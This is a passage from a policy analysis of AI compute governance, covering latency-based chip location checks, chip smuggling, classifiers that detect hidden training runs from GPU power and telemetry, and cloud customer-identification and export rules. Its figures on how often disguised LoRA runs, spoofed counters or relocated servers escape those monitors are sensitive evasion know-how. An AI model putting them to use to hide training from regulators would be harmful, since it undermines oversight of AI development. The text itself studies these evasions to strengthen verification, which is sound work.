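An owner can delay a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner needs a faster connection than the verifier assumed. Radio links can be faster than fiber, so a cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The server in Seoul would then need a reply in under 4 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne's experiments with real connections suggest that under this stricter rule, chips in permitted places might fail the test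 more than half the time.

Stealing the private key would defeat the method, because a different device near the landmark server could then sign the replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests. An attacker could also take over the landmark servers.

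### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Engineers have demonstrated a rudimentary location check on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It is optional, so it can help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler could leave it off. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers.

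The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version does not specifically require delay-based location checks. The Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead, and it would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, which would give owners time to prepare.

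The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

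The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills to it. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls on December 3 (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*), so no tracking requirement was yet law.

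Even if it passes, the act would not cover most of the world's AI chips, because it applies only to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

### What a location result shows

If the key is secure, a successful check shows that a particular chip is roughly where its owner says, but not who is using it or for what. A server in Kuala Lumpur would give the same result whether it was idle, answering customers' questions, or fine-tuning a model on artillery manuals for someone in another country.

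Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify. They rate delay-based checks as highly effective for verifying location. They give lower ratings to two methods of checking how a chip is used, with medium effectiveness for auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer and low effectiveness for comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business.

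### Chips that must stay in inspected sites

Location checks are more useful if an agreement requires registered chips to stay in inspected facilities. Removing a chip would then be a violation, whatever its owner did with it. An automated check can also cover every chip, whereas random inspections at a large site would probably miss a single server moved elsewhere.

But delay measurements are too coarse to detect a short move. An extra tenth of a millisecond anywhere in the exchange adds 10 km to the maximum distance, so an operator could probably move a server across town unnoticed. Preventing this takes physical measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in each facility and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

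Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting the deadline would be good evidence that a chip had not gone to a distant country, but someone with a hidden server room nearby could also meet it.

Broken chips create another gap in monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million registered chips would break and stop replying to location checks each year. An owner could report eight working chips as broken unless inspectors insisted on collecting them.

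If chip registers and location checks worked, anyone adapting a model on registered chips would have to do it where inspectors could install meters and read logs. Inspectors would still have to recognize the run from its power use or telemetry.

### Chips outside any register

Some chips appear in legitimate sales records and then disappear from them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Large shipments can leave traces in trade statistics, but a single server would be too small to notice. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page.

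Small quantities of export-controlled chips are also easy to find for sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month. One alleged smuggler on Epoch AI's list was a college student with six A100s, the model before the H100.

US law cannot require Huawei to build location checks into its Ascend chips, but an agreement that included China could. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That output severely limits how many frontier models China could train on Huawei chips alone, but it is far more than small adaptation runs need.

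Older accelerators are difficult to add to a register retroactively. Epoch AI's ownership data starts in 2022 and leaves out the 17,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had at the end of that year, because their types are unclear and the company has probably retired many of them. Some older chips also lack the built-in security needed to sign a reply to a location check. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external devices might be able to monitor such chips, but leave open whether the devices would work in every case.

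Almost all of these schemes leave out consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI counts only the flagship AI chips of six companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis. A complete register of accelerators would therefore omit the RTX 3090 used to train a 14-billion-parameter model in the MegaTrain test. Including such cards would mean recording the owners of gaming computers, which Shavit deliberately avoided.

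## Experiments in recognizing training from power and telemetry

A chip's built-in sensors report its power, temperature and memory use (telemetry), and instruments outside the chip can measure the current it draws. Researchers have used both kinds of data to classify the workloads a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the built-in sensors of nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single GPU. Both studies included recordings of ordinary fine-tuning, including LoRA, so their results are more relevant to adaptation runs than most research on compute monitoring.

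### How training differs from running a model

A model needs only a forward pass to read a text. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. With LoRA, training takes slightly more than twice as much as reading.

Rahman and Tajdari regard the extra energy training uses as a physical constraint that nobody can avoid. But measuring a chip's energy use does not show how many tokens it has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens may use as much energy as training. Processing a long prompt also loads the chip in much the same way as training. In a test of 286 configurations that involved no training, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to rely on how the signals change over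 time.

The clearest pattern is a brief drop in the chip's power draw during the weight update that follows the backward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units are largely idle. The drop is shorter and easier to miss with LoRA, which updates only the adapter.

Training on many chips produces a power rhythm mostly because the chips pause after each step to exchange results. A single GPU has no such pause. Kimpson and colleagues read the built-in power counter of one A100 during training and found that the repeating cycle changed its draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%. A fast external probe can detect brief drops that a slow counter probably averages out.

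### Nine built-in counters

In a June 2026 study, Rahman (MIRI) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, though the workload counts in one of the paper's tables add up to only 149. The hardware ranged from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200 data-center accelerator. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 42 that used ordinary LoRA and 421 that were disguised. Another 352 used finished models, and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

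Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard Nvidia GPU counters once a second. These show how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. Reading them doesn't slow the chip noticeably or reveal the model's weights or training data.

The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, a classifier in which hundreds of decision trees vote, labeled each window as training or not. It labeled 98.2% of windows correctly, recognizing 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows. These figures include disguised runs, but only of kinds that also appeared in the classifier's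 training data. For undisguised workloads of kinds absent from that data, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

The 3.06% false-positive rate applies to single windows, not to whole runs or customers, so a chip that only ran models would trigger about four false flags an hour. Some workloads would probably trigger far more than others, and the total across all lawful users could be very large. A regulator could require several flags in a row before investigating, or raise the threshold and accept missing more training.

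The classifier transferred well to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, it still classified undisguised work on that model with at least 99.4% accuracy. But a classifier trained on a single consumer card often got fewer than half of the windows from data-center chips right. A monitor therefore needs recordings from a variety of GPUs, but not from every model.

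The study is weaker evidence about LoRA. Ordinary LoRA runs made up only about 5% of the training runs, so the overall accuracy would have been nearly as high even if the classifier had done badly on them.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp's study of September 2026 has much more data on LoRA. They used a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field around a cable, to measure the current to one H200 about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model in four states: running, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a form of training that updates the weights less often.

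The classifier first classified each recording as AI work or not, and then classified the AI work as training or not. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". LoRA accounted for 170 of the 930 recordings. Even if every error had been on a LoRA recording, the classifier would have been right on more than 80% of the LoRA recordings.

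Such a probe does not need an especially high sampling rate. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 measurements a second, accuracy fell by only two percentage points, because almost all of the signal is at low frequencies.

The recordings differed from real use in two ways. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, which a monitor sampling at random might miss. The recordings of running models covered only the reading of text, whereas a chatbot also generates answers token by token. Reading resembles training more closely than generating does, so leaving out generation probably made the test harder, but it leaves open how well the classifier would work on a commercial service.

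*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that such a classifier can fail on unfamiliar work. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to a small language model on an H200. The classifier trained only on ordinary recordings wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which the model was processing prompts, while the one also trained on recordings of disguised training flagged all of them. Kimpson used different measuring equipment, which may explain part of this result, but making a classifier better at catching disguised runs can evidently make it worse at recognizing innocent work.

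Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and a detector flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those from LoRA. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, which makes the low false-alarm rate less impressive.

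An alarm from this detector means only that the work was undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings of declared work, the detector flagged all prompt reading. When the reference was recorded in one short session, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A cloud company with many customers would have to record far more kinds of work than the three in this test and keep the recordings up to date.

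None of these three studies included reinforcement learning. In the LMSYS run on Kimi K3, 60 training steps took 12 hours, or 12 minutes each, and the GPUs spent part of each step generating answers. Many 5- or 30-second windows of such a run would show only text generation, so monitoring would require much longer windows. The studies also left out systems like KTransformers, in which the server's CPU does much of the arithmetic. GPU sensors would miss that part, although a power meter on the whole server would include it.

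### Detection of disguised runs

Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, also tested disguised training, in which the user changes how a run uses the chip so that its signals look more like those of other work. The most informative results are for disguises missing from the classifier's training data, since a real monitor won't have examples of every disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on training disguised in 20 ways. It detected an average of 92.2% of the disguised training when it hadn't been trained on that kind of disguise. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs. The rate fell below 90% for five kinds of disguise, all on single GPUs. Two of these were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and it detected 87% of the one for full fine-tuning and 43% of the one for LoRA. The 43% is a rough figure because it comes from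 only three variants. After the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all training that used that disguise.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of four disguises. For three of them, detection was at least 99% even when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise. For the fourth, disguised LoRA, the 95% confidence interval was 48 to 88%. They then added a rule to detect the short drop in power during a weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that no benign recording in their collection would trigger it. The lack of extra false alarms in that collection therefore doesn't show how the rule would perform elsewhere.

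| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine built-in counters, once a second | Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second | Current in the power cable, 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result | 98.2% of windows classified correctly | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
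| Detection of disguised LoRA of an unseen kind | 43% | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added rule | Not tested |

### Whether training on one GPU matters less

Rahman and Tajdari call training on a single GPU "much less important" than training on several. This is reasonable for agreements on frontier models, which take thousands of chips to train, but single-GPU training is one of the main cases for adaptation. All 17 models in Gargiulo and Kulp's study were trained on one GPU, and LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model can fit on one H100.

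How hard fine-tuning is to detect depends on the method. Full fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 208 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or three H100s, unless the developer uses a memory-saving method. Disguise hardly worked at all for training on several GPUs. Detection rates were lowest for LoRA on one GPU, which is also one of the cheapest ways to adapt a model.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that disguising training requires too much computation to be practical at frontier scale. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. A developer who needs 10,000 chips for weeks could hardly accept that slowdown. But a run that normally takes 5 to 6 GPU-hours would take only about 18 with the largest slowdown, which is less than a day on one chip.

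Short runs also give a monitor less time to detect them. In their simulation of a data center's power use, Kimpson and colleagues found that one disguise hid large training runs in up to 73% of five-minute windows. By combining windows, their test detected 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The test would have missed most of the rest however long it ran. Many adaptation runs would finish within the first hour.

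Still, someone trying to hide a training run on a monitored GPU would probably be caught. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed an average of 6.2% of runs across the 14 kinds of single-GPU disguise designed without knowledge of the classifier. People who fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons have no motive to disguise it, and their runs are easy to recognize.

### Readings that a monitor can trust

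All of these detection rates assume that the readings are genuine. Genuine readings from the built-in counters are fairly accurate. In a check on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that for ordinary work, each additional watt reported by the GPU corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall socket. But someone with full control of a server may be able to make the software report false values, a problem that a better classifier cannot fix.

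Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that a monitor would need against the hardware's owner. Counter readings must reach the monitoring software by a route the owner cannot tamper with. The chip must sign the readings with a key stored in its hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from resubmitting old readings. The server must prove that it is running the approved monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant counters and verified monitoring software of this kind do not yet exist.

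The problem is smaller when a customer rents a server and the cloud company controls the operating system that reads the counters, because the company can collect the readings itself and the customer cannot easily change them. A regulator would still have to trust the company. If whoever is adapting the model owns the machine, nobody else can collect either kind of measurement without the owner's cooperation.

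An external probe does not rely on the chip's own software, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring by the authorities. Their probe measured only one GPU, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs either, so monitoring an eight-GPU server might take eight probes.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (February 2026) looked for evidence that does not depend on trustworthy counters or a probe. They note that even the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log. In their tests, an outside computer sends the GPU a problem and times the answer, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with other work. Three tests keep different parts of the GPU busy with calculations. The fourth stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and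 checks at unpredictable times that it is still there.

The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of data on an H100, moving the data to the server's ordinary memory delayed the answer by over 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much space that it pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory, causing a visible delay. The test slowed the chip very little but used most of its memory. The other three tests used less memory but more power, and those based on hashing and on long sequential calculations noticeably slowed the models running on the chip.

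This is much weaker evidence than the classifiers provide. Monfared and colleagues tested their method alongside models that were generating text, not training, and reported no error rates. A slow answer shows that the GPU is busy but not what it is doing. The memory test detects a shortage of memory, so it is better suited to detecting very large models than LoRA on a small one.

### Meters farther from the chip

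A meter on the whole building is easier to install and protect than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when it took at least two readings a second. But each of these runs used 90% of the data center's AI power. The simulation treated four fine-tuning runs, which together used 5%, as normal background that the detector had to ignore. The detection rate therefore applies to large training runs, not to fine-tuning.

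The same team also tried to estimate how much computing a chip had done from its total energy use. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to the chip's full capacity. With much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9% of capacity.

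Even if only 5.9% of computation is unexplained, that could be enough to fine-tune a model. Eight H100s can perform about 6.8 × 10^20 operations in a day at their theoretical peak. If the 5.9% figure for A100s also applied to them, up to 4 × 10^19 operations could remain unexplained, which is five times what it takes to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens.

### Permitted and forbidden fine-tuning

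None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could tell a permitted fine-tuning run from a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari put all training in a single category, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their method reveals nothing about the data, because cloud customers would object to a monitor that read their proprietary information. But this also means the method could not identify a run's purpose.

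The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Kimpson tested what happens when the detector's reference recordings of declared work include full fine-tuning. When fine-tuning made up only 7% of those recordings, the detector no longer flagged any of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. If an agreement allowed an operator to declare fine-tuning, the detector would presumably accept later runs of the same type, whatever their purpose.

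The content of the data could in principle affect power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied by a factor of up to 1.9, depending on the values it multiplied. But they compared artificial extremes, from all zeros to numbers chosen to maximize energy use. Two collections of ordinary text would produce much more similar values, and these measurements give no reason to expect that a monitor could tell the collections apart.

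A classifier could be used to enforce a rule that a data center may run models but not train them, because any confirmed training would be a violation. Kimpson and colleagues point out that if the rules permit some fine-tuning, their building-level detector would also respond to the permitted runs. A detector on each chip could show inspectors which GPU trained a model and when, but they would still need to find out who had used it and what data the model was trained on.

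## What cloud companies and export rules record about rented computing

A cloud company may already know who was using its GPUs. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the first full account of what such companies record. They drew on six interviews with large and small providers and the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Lambda Labs. They propose that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. Their proposal concerns frontier training on thousands of chips, but providers keep most of the same records on a customer who rents one server.

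### What a provider knows about its customers

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, login times | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by slowing the work down |
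| Server | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | Partly, by slowing the work down |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers use these records to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. They may charge for a server by the second or by the hour, and they also meter the data that enters and leaves it.

The billing records are the most reliable, and they set an upper limit on how much computing a customer can have done. For eight H100s rented for a day, that limit is the 6.8 × 10^20 operations calculated earlier. This rules out a large training run on that server, but it can't confirm a small one, because the customer could have spent the same 24 hours running a chatbot.

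The other technical records are less useful for one server than for a large cluster. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to stand out because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns. The chips in a single server exchange data inside the machine, so the provider's network equipment doesn't record it. Traffic in and out of the server is ambiguous, because a customer has to load about 26 GB of weights for a 13-billion-parameter model whether they want to fine-tune it or only run it. A provider that stored detailed power or processor readings could apply the classifiers described in the previous section.

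Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code, data or settings, because they design their services to keep these private. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently check these details without seeing them directly. Confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a sealed environment that the provider can't read, might eventually let customers prove certain facts about a run without revealing the data. For now, a company that rents out a server knows far less about a run than one that hosts the fine-tuning itself and receives the training examples.

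Providers may also hold less identity information than the table suggests, because a privacy policy lists what a company may collect, which is not always what it has on a given customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarizes comments from the industry and others, who reported that providers have no uniform set of information they require before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

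### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

That document proposed a know-your-customer rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The main concern was hackers, who could rent American servers for an attack, abandon them and quickly rent others.

Under the proposed rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity and collect a name, address, telephone number, email address and payment details before opening an account. For a company, it would also have needed the names of people who controlled the business or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would have logged the IP address and time of each access, and kept all this information for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. American customers would have been exempt, but providers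 would have had to make reasonable efforts to confirm that they were American.

The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have applied to a foreigner who rented one server for an hour. However, providers would have had to keep only identity records. They could have deleted records of the type of chip, the hours and the power used whenever they no longer needed them.

The proposal would also have required a provider to notify the Commerce Department if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. The main category of large models began at tens of billions of parameters, and the department was to set more precise technical conditions later. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model would probably not have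 required a report, but fine-tuning Kimi K3 might have, however little compute it took. The requirement applied only to training the provider knew about, though, and a provider's billing records don't show which model a customer has loaded.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The part on AI training relied on a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked, while the identity checks relied on a January 2021 order. The November 2026 export rule amends other parts of the regulations and does not adopt the proposal.

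The European Union does not appear to have an equivalent rule. Heim and colleagues mention that the EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and similar figures. These figures cover the whole site and do not identify customers. An eight-GPU server running for a day would account for less than 0.01% of the electricity that a 500 kW site can use in a year.

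The United Kingdom does not appear to have a customer-identification rule for cloud companies either. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires several kinds of internet service to collect their users' real identities, but it does not single out AI training.

### The export rule of November 2026

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computing power as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. So a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could generally still rent them from a data center in another country.

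The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the rental of computing power to some foreign companies from November 19, 2026. Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rental itself does not require a license. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea.

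Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system.

If a data center begins supplying more than the limit to such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator also needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS decides each application individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. It also formally removed the unenforced control on model weights discussed earlier.

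The limit may still change. BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the limit a key issue for companies to comment on.

### What fits below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data center would reach the limit with about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It would reach the limit with 300 of AMD's faster MI355X chips, which have a TPP of about 40,000 each.

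At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second and could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in just under four days. Because the rule limits capacity but not the length of a run, a company could use those chips for a year and reach nearly 10^25 FLOP.

The table compares some of the hardware setups described earlier with the limit by size only, because not all of them belonged to Chinese companies or used rented chips.

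| Setup | Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 H100 | 15,800 | 0.1% |
| One eight-GPU server | 8 H100s | 126,000 | 1% |
| Nvidia-based recipe for fully fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 | 256 H100s | 4.0 million | 34% |
| Training of DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s | 8.1 million | 67% |
| Enough memory for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 | 560 H100s | 8.8 million | 74% |
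| Cursor's part of Composer 2, if done in four to seven weeks | 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 13 times the limit |

The rule would seriously slow a Chinese company that wanted to use rented chips for training on the scale of Composer 2. Cursor's part of that training would take one to two years on 760 H100s. But almost every other adaptation run described so far would fit below the limit. So would the whole training of DeepSeek-V3, which would take about five months on 760 chips of the kind DeepSeek used. The rule is meant to restrict the training and running of advanced models, so it unsurprisingly allows small runs.

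The rule could still lead some data centers to collect better information about small customers. A data center with thousands of H100s has to find out where its customers and their parent companies are based, because otherwise it can't count the chips that companies from the listed countries are using in total. BIS expects data centers to investigate customers' ownership for this reason. A data center with fewer than 760 H100s can't exceed the limit unless it is linked to others, so it has much less reason to investigate them.

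It isn't entirely clear how to calculate the total. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applied to each company separately, the operator of even a very large data center would have little reason to look closely at a customer with one server.

The rule also appears to leave out servers that have never left the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. The 2024 proposal would have covered those servers if a foreign customer rented them.

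### One server rented for a day

A company that rents a server with eight H100s for 24 hours could fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens about 35 times. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the rental would cost $384.

The provider's records would probably show the customer's email address, payment card and IP addresses, and that the customer rented eight chips for 24 hours. They might also show that the server used about 200 kWh of electricity and how much data entered and left it. The customer's bank would have a record of the payment. None of these records would show whether the customer trained a model or what data it used.

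If the customer and the server are both in the United States, neither the export rule nor the 2024 proposal would require a report, even if the proposal had become law. The AI laws discussed earlier would not require one either, because the customer's own compute would be tens of thousands of times below their thresholds. (A company that modifies a model already above California's threshold is a possible exception.)

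If the customer is a Chinese company and the server is in Germany, the rental uses about 1% of the export rule's limit. The rental would matter only if the data center already supplied 94 such servers to companies from the listed countries, because the 95th would take it just over the limit. The operator would then need a license for its chips but would not have to find out what this customer had done with the server.

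Other export rules restrict particular buyers and uses, no matter how much computing is involved. A provider can check a customer's name against a government blacklist, but it is much less likely to notice a forbidden use because it doesn't see the data.

The records are less trustworthy if the cloud company adapts the model itself or works closely with the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that the company and the developer then have a strong incentive to collude in false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and, in the longer term, requiring cloud companies to keep a sufficient distance from their customers.

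### Resellers and privately owned machines

Some customers rent servers through a reseller, which rents them from a larger company. The larger company records the chips and hours under the reseller's account, and only the reseller deals with the actual customer. In its 2024 proposal, BIS warned that foreign resellers might not keep track of customers' identities, which would make it harder for investigators to obtain a name through legal orders. The proposal would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers and reported large training runs.

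The November rule covers indirect access, so computing that a Chinese company rents through a reseller still counts toward the limit. But a reseller with a few dozen servers has too little capacity to reach the limit by itself.

Peer-to-peer markets such as Vast.ai let people rent out machines they own. An investigator might need information from both the marketplace, which has the customer's account and payment details, and the owner, who has the machine and the electricity bill. The owner may be able to see more of the customer's work than a cloud company could, but is unlikely to know what to look for.

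The 2024 proposal defined a provider as any "United States person" who offers computing infrastructure. Read literally, this would have included an individual who rented out a gaming computer. That person would have needed a written program for identifying foreign customers, though BIS would have allowed small providers a simpler one. The November rule has little effect on such owners because they have far fewer than 760 H100s. Independent owners who don't pool their machines would probably not count as linked data centers either.

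Work divided between several providers is also harder to trace, because each has only part of the record.

### Using the records in an investigation

Heim and colleagues want providers' records to help governments follow AI development, link accounts to real people and companies, and support investigations after something goes wrong. Banks and telephone companies already keep information that investigators can demand later. Cloud companies could do the same, keeping detailed records confidential and releasing them only in response to a warrant or another legal order.

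Investigating small adaptation runs after the fact seems the most realistic use of the records. If police found a fine-tuned model on a suspect's computer, a cloud company might be able to confirm that the suspect rented eight H100s the week before the file's creation date. The suspect couldn't easily dispute the billing record, and login times and IP addresses might show who was using the account.

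Investigators need to start with a suspect, an account or at least an IP address. Almost everyone on a list of people who rented an eight-GPU server in a given week would be doing ordinary work. The records are therefore much better for checking a suspicion than for finding a run that nobody suspects.

A determined customer may also have given a false identity. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could investigate customers more thoroughly, for example by commissioning reports on who really owns a company. They consider this feasible because very few customers need enough compute to train a frontier model. Investigating every customer who rents one server this way would be far too expensive. Heim and colleagues also suggest that regulators could exempt customers who use little compute.

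### Objections to identity checks

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for views on customer identification in 2021. Many supported record-keeping requirements, but some predicted that skilled hackers would avoid the checks. Most commenters worried about substantial costs. Others warned that if BIS could block foreign customers' accounts, those customers might move to foreign cloud companies.

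The 2024 proposal drew similar criticism. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of covered services was vague enough to include almost any website where users enter information. This seems exaggerated, since the definition required that customers be able to run software they choose. For the same reason, the definition might not have covered a hosted fine-tuning service that runs only the provider's software. i2Coalition also complained that BIS had offered no substantial evidence that the rule would work.

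In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, made the same complaint about evidence and added that foreign customers might lose trust in American cloud companies if the government appeared to be interfering with their accounts. These comments were mainly about hacking, but the doubts about effectiveness apply even more strongly to fine-tuning, because verifying a customer's name reveals little about what they trained a model to do.

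Heim and colleagues take the privacy concerns seriously but think they are manageable for frontier AI, because only a few companies train such models and European data-protection law protects individuals much more than companies. This argument is weaker for small adaptation runs, since the people who rent single servers include students, researchers and hobbyists. Foreign customers may also worry about who can demand the records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under a surveillance law, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

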